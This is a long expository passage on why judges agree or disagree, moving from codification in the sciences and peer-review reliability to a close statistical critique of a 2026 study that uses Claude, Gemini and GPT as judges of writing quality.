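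It is hard to correct a judge's mistakes without also imposing a taste. The missed clue is a fact about the text, so Omar can check it. But if Ruth tells him he has failed to appreciate the plot, she may be pointing out a beauty he would enjoy if he noticed it, as Hume hoped a good critic could, or she may be asking him to adopt her standard. He might also change his score because she is senior or because he wants to go home. The change is good evidence that his first score was mistaken only if he can say what he missed and it would have counted under the standards he already held.

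## The view that the field's standards decide the effect of knowledge

If Ruth shows Omar a clue that he missed, their scores for the story will probably move closer together. If she lends him a history of the plotless novel, he will also learn something, but it is unlikely to make him agree with her verdict and may give him new reasons to like stories that she can't finish.

A middle position on disagreement builds on this contrast. It holds that knowledge brings judges together where it consists of standards the whole field shares, and divides them where it gives them more ways to value the work. On this view, training should make algebra examiners agree more and poetry critics agree less. Someone who takes this view can accept most of what Hume said about missed details and most of what his opponents say about taste, on the grounds that they had different tasks in mind.

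### Codification in the sciences

The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton introduced the usual terms for this idea in the early 1970s. They called a science codified to the extent that its practitioners have consolidated their findings into compact, interdependent theories. A physics student who learns a few laws can work out the motion of a pendulum, a planet or a tide without memorising each case. In a less codified field, newcomers have to learn many loosely connected findings, and they don't all learn the same ones.

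Zuckerman and Merton expected codification to affect how scientists judge one another's work. If a field has a tight theory, a referee can see where a new result fits and which existing claims it would overturn. Two referees in such a field should therefore agree more easily on how important the result is.

In their survey of 83 journals, physics journals rejected about a quarter of submissions, while journals in history, literature and philosophy rejected more than 80 per cent. This may be because physicists share clear standards and can use them to hold back weak papers before submitting. But a rejection rate also depends on how many pages a journal can print, and on whether its editors would rather risk publishing a bad paper or rejecting a good one.

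Law has no theory comparable to Newton's laws, so the legal briefs described earlier are codified only in a looser sense. The middle position is that standards matter more than theory, although a theory is a good way to get everyone to hold the same standards.

### Tasks from which experts can learn

Psychologists reached a similar idea by trying to explain conflicting findings about experts. Decision researchers tended to report that experts judged badly, while researchers who studied thinking and memory reported that experts were remarkably good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to the experts each group had chosen. The decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the others had mainly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics.

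Shanteau's theory was that competence depends on the features of the task as well as the person. These are the main ones:

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it changes |
| they judge objects | they judge human behaviour |
| similar cases keep coming back | each case is new |
| they find out whether they were right | they rarely find out |
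| they can break the problem into parts | they have to take it whole |
| they have objective methods of analysis | they have only their impressions |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |

Feedback is probably the main link between this list and agreement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Weather forecasters in one city all find out the next day whether it rained, so they can all correct their judgment against the same outcome. Magazine editors hear from different readers about different stories. Years of practice should therefore make the forecasters agree more, while the editors could come to disagree, like the two who differed over ghost stories.

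Using the list to predict agreement raises two problems. Shanteau set out to explain competence, and competent judges may still differ. The last row also already includes agreement among experts, so predicting agreement from the whole list partly assumes the answer. Leaving out that row removes the circularity, but the remaining rows do not always give a clear prediction. A short story stays the same from one reading to the next, and an editor can assess its dialogue and its ending separately, which both count in the editor's favour. But no event shows that a story was good in the way that rain shows a forecast was right.

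### Physicists and sociologists at the research frontier

If codification decides how far judges agree, physicists should agree about new physics more than sociologists agree about new sociology. Cole (1983), in *The Hierarchy of the sciences?*, drew together seven years of his own studies comparing the natural and social sciences and concluded that they differed much less than most people assumed. According to the encyclopedia article *Hard and soft science*, he found no significant difference in how codified the fields were. He did find that social science textbooks relied on more recent work.

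Cole explained this by separating the core of a science from its research frontier. The core is the small set of theories, methods and model examples that nearly everyone in the field accepts and that textbooks teach. The frontier is current research, most of which will never enter the core. Two physicists who would mark a mechanics examination identically may still differ over a new paper as much as two sociologists would, because nobody yet knows which new results will last.

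Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), however, in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, defended the older idea that the sciences differ, with consensus becoming harder to reach as researchers move from simple phenomena, such as particles, to complex ones, such as human behaviour. Their evidence comes from patterns in published papers, which are an indirect guide to whether two people would reach the same verdict on a paper.

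Journals produce more direct evidence when they send one manuscript to several referees. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 70 agreement coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean Cohen's kappa was 0.17 (26 coefficients) and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 (44 coefficients). Both are low, but the difference between them has no particular meaning because they come from separate sets of coefficients.

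Even 0.34 may overstate how much referees agree. Studies of more manuscripts found less agreement, with the expected coefficient falling from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies mostly get published when their coefficients are high.

The choice of statistic also affects how poor the agreement looks. Kappa falls when judges give most items the same verdict, as it did for Ruth and Omar's mostly accepted pile. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues for replacing Cohen's kappa with an alternative and reports that referees agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject.

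Bornmann and colleagues found no significant effect of discipline, and they take this as support for Cole. The support is weak because only seven of the 44 coefficients in that analysis came from the natural sciences. The social sciences averaged about 0.33, and the margin of error around the comparison is consistent with a natural-science average from about 0.19 to 0.46. The result is evidence against a very large difference between fields but not against a moderate one.

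Comparisons between fields are better when one funding agency reviews every subject by the same procedure. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Reviewers rated each proposal from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation was highest in the humanities (0.319) and lowest in the biosciences (0.183), nearly the reverse of what would be expected if reviewers agreed more in more codified fields.

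But an intraclass correlation also rises when the items differ more in quality, and the humanities proposals differed a great deal. Mutz and colleagues fitted a model that lets ratings vary more in some fields than in others. From its estimates one can work out how widely the reviewers of a single proposal scattered, in points:

| Field | ICC in the model | Variance between proposals | Standard deviation among reviewers of one proposal |
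|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 0.21 | 35.5 | 11.6 |
| Humanities | 0.34 | 80.6 | 12.5 |
| Biosciences | 0.15 | about 29 | 12.7 |
| Social sciences | 0.23 | 71.2 | 15.6 |

Measured in points, the natural scientists were the closest together and the social scientists the furthest apart, as Zuckerman and Merton would have expected. The humanities are an exception, since their reviewers were about as close as the bioscientists. The scatter also includes differences in leniency, because different people reviewed different proposals. Still, much of the humanities' lead in the coefficients comes from the variety of their proposals, so the coefficients alone do not show that the humanities had the firmest shared standards in Austria.

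Peer review therefore counts strongly against the idea that you can predict agreement from the discipline alone, but less against the idea that shared standards produce agreement. A referee for a physics journal may check a derivation, which is a highly codified task, and then judge whether the result matters, for which physicists have no agreed method. The overall rating combines the two judgments. If most submitted papers contain no serious errors, the ratings will mainly reflect how important referees think the results are.

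Some disagreement may also be intended. An editor who sends a paper to one specialist and one generalist wants different opinions. Bornmann and colleagues quote Liv Langfeldt, who studies grant panels and regards low agreement as a possible sign that a panel is highly competent, because its members represent a wide range of views about what makes research valuable.

Comparisons between fields also have a more basic limitation. Nearly all of these referees were already experts, so the figures measure how much experts agree but not how expertise affected their agreement. Physicists whose ratings correlate at 0.3 might agree far more than physics undergraduates would, or slightly less.

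### How more knowledge can lower agreement

The earlier division of scores into shared, personal and passing parts can show how the middle position would work, if one splits the shared component S in two:

- **Q** is the variation that comes from a shared judgement of substance. Both readers notice that the ending follows from the beginning.
- **H** is the variation that comes from shared reliance on surface cues. Both readers give higher marks to longer stories.

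If Q and H vary independently of each other, S = Q + H, and the expected correlation between two judges becomes

r = (Q + H) / (Q + H + P + N),

where P is still the personal component and N passing noise. The independence is a simplification. If the better stories also tend to be longer, then length carries some information about substance, and the split is less clean.

Here are invented figures for a group of beginners and for what a course might do to them in two kinds of task:

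| | Q | H | P | N | Agreement between two judges | Share of variance that reflects substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After a course, codified task | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After a course, aesthetic task | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The beginners agree fairly well, but mostly because the same things mislead them all. Suppose the codified task is marking legal briefs. The course teaches everyone to look up the precedents, so Q triples. It also makes them much less swayed by confident prose and corrects a few private misconceptions about the law, so H and P both fall. Although the judges improve a great deal, agreement rises only from 0.60 to 0.70, because losing three units of shared error offsets most of the four units they gain in shared insight.

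In the aesthetic task, the students of fiction also learn not to be swayed by length and polish, and they pick up a little more of what all good readers notice. But each develops a firmer idea of what fiction is for, so P doubles and agreement falls to 0.40. If Q represents quality, they still judge better than they did as beginners, because the correlation between a single judge's score and Q (the square root of the last column) rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

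Agreement rises if the shared part of the variance, Q + H, grows by a larger proportion than the unshared part, P + N. In the codified task, the shared part grew from 6 to 7 while the unshared part shrank from 4 to 3. In the aesthetic task, the shared part shrank from 6 to 4 while the unshared part grew from 4 to 6.

Agreement can therefore fall even if nobody acquires a taste. If the readers of fiction had given up their reliance on length (H = 1) and gained a little insight (Q = 3) while P and N each stayed at 2, they would correlate at 4/8, or 0.50, still below the beginners' correlation. The same could happen halfway through the course on legal briefs, when students have stopped trusting confident prose but have not yet learned much law.

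So far P has stood for taste in the aesthetic task, but the arithmetic would be the same if it stood for something else. Suppose that Ruth's and Omar's shared parts after the course are as in the last row, with Q = 3 and H = 1, and that Ruth's personal component has stayed at 2. Omar, however, has come away with a half-understood rule that a story must never change its point of view. He now marks down every story that does, including the ones where the change is the whole point, and he doesn't notice the signals that it is deliberate. This lasting blind spot brings his P to 6.5. Ruth's total variance is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8, and Omar's is 3 + 1 + 6.5 + 2 = 12.5. When two judges have different variances, their correlation is the shared part divided by the square root of the product, so

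r = 4 / √(8 × 12.5) = 4 / 10 = 0.40.

The figure is exactly the same for two readers with well-developed tastes. So a fall in agreement doesn't show whether tastes or blind spots caused it, and scoring the stories again wouldn't help, because both are stable.

A rise in agreement is also hard to interpret. If the course on legal briefs had taught everyone to reward a particular style of opening paragraph, the figures might have been Q = 2, H = 5, P = 1 and N = 2. Agreement would again be 0.70, even though the students had learned no law.

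### How much of a standard people can put into words

In the invented examples, someone declares that legal briefs are codified and fiction is not. Real fields are harder to classify, because people can follow a standard they have never made explicit and can fail to share one they have made explicit.

In research by Daniel Ho, food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. More rules did not fix this, but having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement.

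Ho co-wrote *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure how much of what a field rewards can be put into words. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They also collected 317 million judgements of these texts that people had already made for their own purposes, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury giving a story a prize, or Reddit users voting for a joke. The researchers turned this data into 42 tasks in which a computer has to predict which texts people favoured.

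For each task they built three predictors. The first used only programs that check a text mechanically, for example by testing whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second also used a language model's scores for each text on criteria stated in words, such as whether every step of a proof is justified. The third was a language model trained on the texts, the outcomes and the criterion scores, so that it could learn patterns nobody had named.

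Each predictor's score was how often it ranked a text that people favoured above one that they did not, with 0.5 expected from guessing. On upvotes for stories on a Reddit writing forum, the programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria therefore achieved 57 per cent of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Spangher and colleagues call the rest the articulability gap.

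Overlooked criteria would probably have added little to the score for the stories. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling with further searching was 0.668. That estimate comes from a method that ecologists use to count animals. A biologist whose net keeps bringing up fish she has already tagged can infer that there are few others in the lake. Similarly, a search that keeps turning up known criteria has probably found most of them.

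The opposite worry is that the trained model's score was inflated by features such as the time of day a story was posted. When Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of such features, the model's score on the stories fell towards about 0.73. That would cut the gap roughly in half, to 0.06.

Programs and written criteria generally captured more of the predictable preference in codified fields than in subjective ones, but results varied between tasks in the same field. They captured at least 85 per cent in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, though, the share they missed reached 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in coding. Programs that checked the correctness of answers on a mathematics forum hardly predicted which answer the person asking would accept (0.55 at best). Written criteria,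 such as a brief and clear argument, predicted this better (about 0.65). Perhaps most of the answers were correct, which would leave little for a correctness check to distinguish.

Jokes also did not fit the expected ranking. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but on Reddit jokes the written criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable preference. "Misdirection" is a fairly usable criterion, but computers could not check for it mechanically. Across the humour tasks, programs captured only about a third of what the written criteria did.

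How people chose mattered as well as the field, so a field can be codified for its prize juries and much less so for its public. Criteria captured 64 per cent of the predictable preference for academic prizes, 61 per cent for conference acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. In fiction, they captured everything the trained model could predict about editors' best-of lists, compared with 57 per cent for the crowd's upvotes. Gaps also tended to be wider where more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks.

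The gap seems to contain real preferences. In groups of texts with both winners and losers, Spangher and colleagues compared the trained model's top-ranked text with the criteria's. The trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two picked different papers as the likely most cited, people's actual choice matched the trained model's pick 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. Two annotators who read texts from the gap noticed that many were clearly written, contained a twist or did something new. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

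Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, the kind that people have but can't put into words. They reached the gap by ruling out other explanations, so it may still include whatever they failed to rule out. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might have supplied what the automatic searches missed. A language model applied all the written criteria, and it may have misapplied some that a person would find easy. The outcomes are also imperfect signs of preference, since a paper can be cited because it is famous or wrong.

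The researchers had ratings from individual judges only for peer review, so in the other fields they could not separate a shared but unstated standard from differences between individuals. Another limit is that a model that learns to predict a crowd's choices learns Q and H together. The researchers removed the surface cues they could identify, but a crowd may have habits that nobody has thought to look for.

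### Concepts that people share and models can't convey

A companion paper, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tests whether one judge can convey a standard to another in words. The study used 1,270 concepts that people use to judge writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One language model labelled a set of texts according to a concept. Another model saw the texts and labels, but not the concept, and wrote an instruction that might have produced those labels. The concept counted as conveyed if labels based on the new instruction matched the original labels on new texts.

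The researchers repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models of different sizes and projected how each concept would fare as models improved. They judged that 321 concepts already got through and 884 were on course to. The remaining 65 levelled off too low, and none of them got through even with GPT-5.6, a much stronger model. Many of the 65 depend on something outside the text, such as a comedian's persona or a community's in-jokes.

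People often agree on these concepts. Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of human agreement on the 65 concepts and found them for 37. For 28 of those 37, or 76 per cent, agreement was moderate or high, meaning a coefficient of at least 0.40. For instance, annotators agreed on whom a dark meme was mocking with a kappa of 0.72, and on whether a forum post disclosed something personal with a kappa of 0.88. They agreed much less on the originality of a joke's premise, at 0.19.

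The 76 per cent figure leaves out the 28 concepts for which no study was found. The human studies used their own materials, including memes and television scenes, and a language model judged which study's definition was closest to each concept. Some of the annotators had training, which usually involves written guidelines, so their agreement doesn't prove that they relied on something unwritten. The models' difficulty shows only that these models could not convey the concept in words under the test conditions.

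Conversely, a standard can be easy to state without being widely shared. Among the concepts that the models could convey or were on course to convey, 679 had a published study of human agreement, and people agreed poorly on 53 per cent of them. For example, agreement on how funny a joke is had an alpha of 0.12. A model can pass on a definite rule for labelling jokes as funny, and another model can recover it, even though people would not generally accept any such rule.

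These results, together with the wide gaps in peer review and fiction, make it likely that people can share a standard nobody has written down. Two editors who have worked at the same desk for ten years may reject the same manuscripts but explain their decisions quite differently. They learned from the same cases and from each other's reactions, much as the food inspectors did when they began reviewing one another's work.

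The middle position therefore needs a definition of a field's standards that covers more than written rules. If knowledge unites judges, it does so because they come to hold the same standards and apply them in the same way. They can learn to do this from a rulebook, from shared feedback or through a long apprenticeship. But a broader definition makes it tempting to call a field codified whenever its experts agree, and then no result could disprove the theory. A fair test has to classify tasks by what judges learn and how they learn it before measuring whether that learning made them agree more.

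## The 2026 experiment that gave language-model judges more knowledge

In March 2026, Song, Zheng and Xu published an experiment in which three language models scored examples of a kind of writing, with and without first stating what they knew about it. With this step, agreement among the models rose in education and academic writing and fell slightly in literature, much as the middle position predicts. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge brings judges closer together where a field has shared standards and reveals real differences of taste where it doesn't. Their figures support this conclusion much less firmly than the abstract suggests.

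### Four stages before a score

The writing tasks came from an existing test, *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,239 writing requests in six domains: academic and engineering, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising and marketing. Song and colleagues gave 100 of these prompts, between 12 and 19 from each domain, to 32 language models. Eight were base models, which have learned only to continue a text. Most of the others were instruct models, which are further trained to follow requests, or "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

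Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT then scored the responses at 11 temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), for a total of 32 × 3 × 100 × 11 = 105,600 evaluations.

In the baseline condition, the judges used WritingBench's own kind of rubric. A language model writes five criteria for each prompt, and a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each and takes the average. The knowledge condition, which Song and colleagues call MERG (Metacognitive Enhanced Rubric Generation), has four stages:

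1. The judge states what it knows about the type of text, including the genre's standards and the signs of excellent, good and poor work.
2. It lists biases that might affect it, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted answers, and ways to counter them.
3. It writes a rubric of exactly five dimensions for this task, with a weight for each and descriptions of what earns a 2, a 5, an 8 and a 10.
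4. It scores each dimension, citing evidence from the text, checks whether any of the listed biases influenced the scores, and calculates the weighted average.

For a Gothic horror story, the baseline criteria included "Suspense" and "Coherence", while the knowledge condition produced "Psychological Ambiguity" and "Restraint in Revelation".

The procedure adds no outside knowledge. Each judge recalls the genre's standards from its training, and no expert or reference book corrects any mistakes. The procedure also changes several things at once, because each judge lists its biases and searches for evidence as well as recalling the standards. Most importantly, each judge has its own rubric, whereas all three shared one in the baseline.

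Because the full procedure is expensive, Song and colleagues applied it only to responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the two models with the highest average scores of the 32. The total of 105,600 therefore describes the baseline, and the knowledge condition doesn't cover responses from lower-scoring models.

### Near-perfect agreement about models, less about texts

In the baseline, the judges agreed almost completely about which models wrote best. Song and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 100 prompts, ranked the 32 models by each judge's averages, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the rankings. The judges agreed less on individual responses, where the average correlation between two judges was 0.72. The correlation was 0.77 for Claude and GPT, 0.71 for Gemini and GPT, and 0.69 for Claude and Gemini. The absolute-agreement ICC was lower, at 0.67, because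 some judges tended to give higher scores than others.

Averaging would produce most of this gap, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. If the scores for one model's responses have a variance of 4 and two judges share 72 per cent of it, the unshared variance is 1.12. Averaging over 100 responses reduces that to about 0.01, whereas the 32 models' average scores, which run from 1.2 to 7.8, have a variance of about 2.5. The two judges' averages would correlate at more than 0.99, unless one judge consistently favoured particular models.

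A developer who has checked that judges rank models correctly still knows little about whether they can choose the better of two good answers. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues compared language-model judges with people and found worryingly low correlations between the two when the models being compared performed similarly.

Agreement was also lower for models that wrote better. The absolute-agreement ICC was 0.75 for base models, 0.63 for thinking models, and 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1, the best writer. Song and colleagues infer that judges rely on guesswork and surface cues when quality is high. Restriction of range could produce the same result, since good answers tend to be similar in quality. The weakest model is an exception to the pattern but also fits this explanation, because its responses were almost uniformly bad and the correlation between its judges was the lowest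 of the 32 (0.595). Song and colleagues attribute the exception to judges disagreeing about how to penalise incoherent text.

### Agreement after the knowledge stages

With the four stages, the correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 for one of the two writers and from 0.667 to 0.529 for the other. The correlation rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and fell by 0.06 in literature. Finance and politics were in between, but the text gives no figures for them and does not discuss advertising.

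The abstract gives the two rises as "+22%" and "+27%", but these are differences between correlations, of 0.22 and 0.27. If the judges had correlated at 0.60 on education, a rise of 0.22 would take them to 0.82, a 37 per cent increase, while a 22 per cent increase would take them only to 0.73. Elsewhere the paper describes the overall falls as 21 to 34 per cent. Those are percentages of the starting values, so they can't be compared directly with the rises. As differences between correlations, the overall falls were 0.14 and 0.22.

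### How much of the agreement comes from sharing a rubric

Agreement might have fallen simply because the judges were no longer scoring the same things. If Ruth gives marks for plot and Omar for prose, their totals will diverge even if each would have accepted the other's score on either question. Song and colleagues examined this by restoring the common rubric step by step:

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's responses | Qwen3-235B's responses |
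|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each wrote its own rubric | 0.224 | 0.254 |
| The names of the five dimensions | 0.543 | 0.702 |
| A whole rubric written by Claude | 0.606 | 0.649 |
| A fixed rubric, reused at every temperature | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Sharing five names, without detailed descriptions of good work, raised the average correlation from about 0.24 to about 0.62, which was nearly all of the gain. The third row shows little further change, although it is not quite comparable with the second because it covers only Gemini and GPT. For that pair alone, receiving Claude's whole rubric changed the correlation from 0.588 to 0.606 on DeepSeek-R1's responses and from 0.680 to 0.649 on Qwen3-235B's.

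Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for 62 per cent of total agreement. They appear to have divided the rise (0.38) by the level reached with shared names (0.62). The result describes these two sets of responses under these instructions, but the paper tends to apply it to published agreement figures in general, which is a mistake.

The experiment, however, strongly supports a rival explanation of the main result. Most of the overall fall in correlation probably came from giving each judge a separate instrument. In the second row, where the judges still went through a version of the knowledge procedure but scored the same five headings, their average correlation was 0.62, close to the baseline average of 0.66.

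The statistic may have changed along with the rubric, which could account for part of the jump from 0.24 to 0.62. Judges who share headings can be compared heading by heading, but judges with different headings can be compared only on their final scores. Song and colleagues' label "Per-Dim" suggests that they used both methods.

They call the agreement produced by a common rubric a "Shared Illusion". That seems too harsh. If an editor tells Ruth and Omar to score a story's plot and they give similar scores, their agreement about the plot may be real. But it doesn't show that they would have chosen to judge the story by its plot, or that plot is what makes it good.

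A later experiment with human ratings shows that a rubric can increase agreement without improving the scores. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies score news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. They found the parts of each rubric where the judges disagreed most often and had a language model rewrite them more clearly. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other parts in the same way.

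On the news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.069 higher with the clarified rubric than with the original (95 per cent interval 0.046 to 0.092) and 0.074 higher than with the control. The judges' correlation with expert ratings showed no detectable change (a difference of −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two sets of texts, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. Their gain is much smaller than the one Song and colleagues obtained, but Han and Kim started from a rubric that all the judges already shared.

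### Figures that are hard to reconcile

The first row of the rubric table seems to be the knowledge condition, because the judges went through the four stages and wrote separate rubrics. But their correlations are 0.224 and 0.254 in that row and 0.426 and 0.529 in the main comparison. With the lower figures, agreement fell by about 0.4 from the baseline, two or three times as much as in the main comparison.

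The gap may exist because one set of figures comes from a single temperature and the other from an average over all 11, or because one correlates final scores and the other separate dimensions. Failed evaluations could also have left different sets of prompts in the two analyses. Without knowing the cause, a reader can trust the direction of the change more than its size.

The domain results are just as hard to reconcile with the overall results. The domains have roughly equal numbers of prompts, so one might expect the overall change to be near the average of the six domain changes. The changes in education, academic writing and literature add up to +0.43. Finance and politics lie between the extremes, so neither can have fallen by more than 0.06. For the six changes to average even −0.14, the smaller of the overall falls, the correlation in advertising would have to drop by more than 1.1,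 from a typical baseline to about −0.5. The judges would then tend to rank the advertisements in opposite orders. That is hard to believe, especially since all three judges gave almost identical scores to the one advertising text among the paper's detailed cases.

The figures could still be consistent, because a correlation over all the prompts is not an average of the correlations within domains. It also depends on whether judges agree about which domains have the better responses. Here is an invented example, in which both judges' scores vary equally:

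| | Variance within domains | Covariance within domains | Variance between domain averages | Covariance between domain averages | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rubric | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 |
| Separate rubrics | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 |

In this example, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 within every domain, but the overall correlation falls by 0.40 because the judges no longer agree about whether, say, the business reports were better than the lesson plans. If something like this happened in the experiment, much of the overall fall came from differences in how strictly the judges scored whole types of writing, and had little to do with deep disagreement about particular texts. The domain changes may also have been calculated for only one of the two writers, or at a different temperature, in which case they aren't components of the overall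 change.

The results by language are also inconsistent with the overall fall of 0.22 in agreement. At temperature 0, agreement on DeepSeek-R1's responses rose by 0.07 for English prompts and fell by 0.20 for Chinese prompts. For Qwen3-235B, it fell by 0.19 in English and rose by 0.10 in Chinese. No weighted average of these changes can produce a fall of 0.22, because the largest fall among them is 0.20.

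### Does the domain pattern rule out noise?

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge must have worked differently in different fields. If the four stages had merely made scoring more erratic, they argue, agreement should have dropped in every domain. And if the new procedure had caused disagreement by making judging more complex, agreement should not have risen in education and academic writing.

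This addresses only noise that affects every domain equally, not sampling error, which is the chance variation that comes from using a particular handful of prompts. Sampling error pushes some domains up and others down, so one should expect it to produce a mixed pattern.

With 12 to 19 prompts per domain, the sampling error is large. For a correlation of 0.6 on 16 prompts, the common formula (1 − r²)/√(N − 1) gives a standard error of about 0.17. This is the writer's own estimate, since the text gives no intervals for the domains. Using N − 3 instead of N − 1, as *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* recommends, gives 0.18.

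Each domain result is a difference between two such correlations. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.24, and even the rise of 0.27 in academic writing would only slightly exceed it. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both conditions used the same prompts and the correlations are averages over three pairs of judges. If these two facts halved it to 0.12, the rises in education and academic writing would be about two standard errors from zero, which is suggestive. The fall of 0.06 in literature would be half a standard error from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.30 to +0.18.

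Testing at 11 temperatures shows how stable the judges are on the same 16 or so prompts, but it adds no new prompts from which to generalise about education or literature.

The results by language also varied widely. Each language had 50 prompts on average, three times as many as each domain, yet the changes ranged from −0.20 to +0.10 and reversed direction between the two models that wrote the responses, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues report a significant interaction (p < 0.05) and suggest that models apply knowledge better in the language that dominated their training. But that doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because the same models (Claude, Gemini and GPT) recalled the knowledge for both sets of responses. The reversal might be due to some other difference between the two sets, or to chance.

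The strength of this pattern as evidence also depends on how the domains are labelled. Education and academic writing count as codified, while politics counts as mixed. But in WritingBench that domain is politics and law, and law has courts, statutes and standard forms. Someone using only the middle position to predict the results might well have put it among the most codified domains. The labels would be stronger evidence if independent readers had assigned them to each prompt before anyone compared the scores.

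The rival explanation doesn't easily account for the two rises, because taking away a shared rubric should reduce agreement. If the judges wrote separate rubrics and still agreed more than before, they may have drawn on common standards of academic writing or teaching, as Song and colleagues believe. They may also have drawn on common prejudices about those fields, or the stricter rubrics may have spread the scores out and so raised the correlation. A larger set of prompts would show whether the rises are real.

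### What the judges disagreed about

For their case studies, Song and colleagues deliberately chose examples from across the range, including some of the largest disagreements. The cases therefore can't show how common each kind of disagreement is, but they do show what some of it consisted of:

| Response | Gemini | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to investors for an education company in China | 9.9 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
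| Patent disclosure based on an academic paper | 10.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Piece of creative fiction | 9.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

On a closer reading, the first two look more like failures, though Song and colleagues describe them as defensible differences over how much weight to give form and substance.

The pitch sought investment after China's 2021 "Double Reduction" policy had banned for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren, but the response never mentioned the policy. The ban might not have applied, because the response presented the company as a provider of vocational education. An investor would still need to know that, and both Claude and GPT marked the response down for the omission. They also found that the stated revenue per user did not produce the totals in the financial projections. Gemini gave full marks for "Strategic Viability" and praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into an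 advantage. Although a judge may reasonably care more about presentation than finance, Gemini overlooked facts that clearly mattered to a criterion it had chosen itself.

The patent disclosure treated zero-knowledge proofs as a form of encryption, when they are a cryptographic method for proving that one knows something without revealing it. Claude and GPT identified the mistake. Gemini gave the document credit for technical depth because of details that it described as "invented" in its own explanation.

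GPT's score for the same document contradicts its written verdict. The verdict, in translation, was that the draft was slightly above medium, of better than average quality but with obvious flaws, yet GPT gave it 3.2 on a scale where 5 meant adequate. GPT may have scored it out of 5 by mistake, since 3.2 would then be a little above the middle. Doubling it gives 6.4, which is Claude's score. The paper treats this case as irreducible pluralism, but a good part of the spread may come from one judge missing an error and another confusing the scale.

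In the fiction task, the prompt asked for narrative prose, and the response was a detailed outline. Claude capped the score for any outline, however good, at 5 or 6 because the prompt hadn't requested one. GPT described the piece as still at the planning stage but gave it 7.1. Gemini praised its "exceptional thematic synthesis". Anyone can check whether the response contains a story by reading it, though readers can differ over how severely to penalise an outline. The judges' main dispute was about whether the writer had done the task, even though this case comes from the subjective end of the range, where Song and colleagues attribute falling agreement to differences in aesthetic judgement.

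Gemini also scored generously beyond these cases. Over the 100 prompts in the knowledge condition, it gave the highest score 90 per cent of the time and averaged 9.0, against 7.1 for Claude and 6.9 for GPT. Claude's and GPT's scores differed by only 1.10 points on average, while Gemini's differed from each of theirs by about 2.3. The scores for a single response spread over more than two points in 78 per cent of cases, and much of that spread comes from Gemini's leniency. A judge that gives nearly everything 9 or 10 also has little room to distinguish good work from excellent work.

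Some cases of agreement are more encouraging. One response was a financial report on a games company's overseas business, and its overseas figures were made up rather than taken from the source document. All three judges found the fabrication and scored the report 4.53, 4.60 and 4.68. With the baseline rubric, it had received 5.0 for the accuracy of its financial data.

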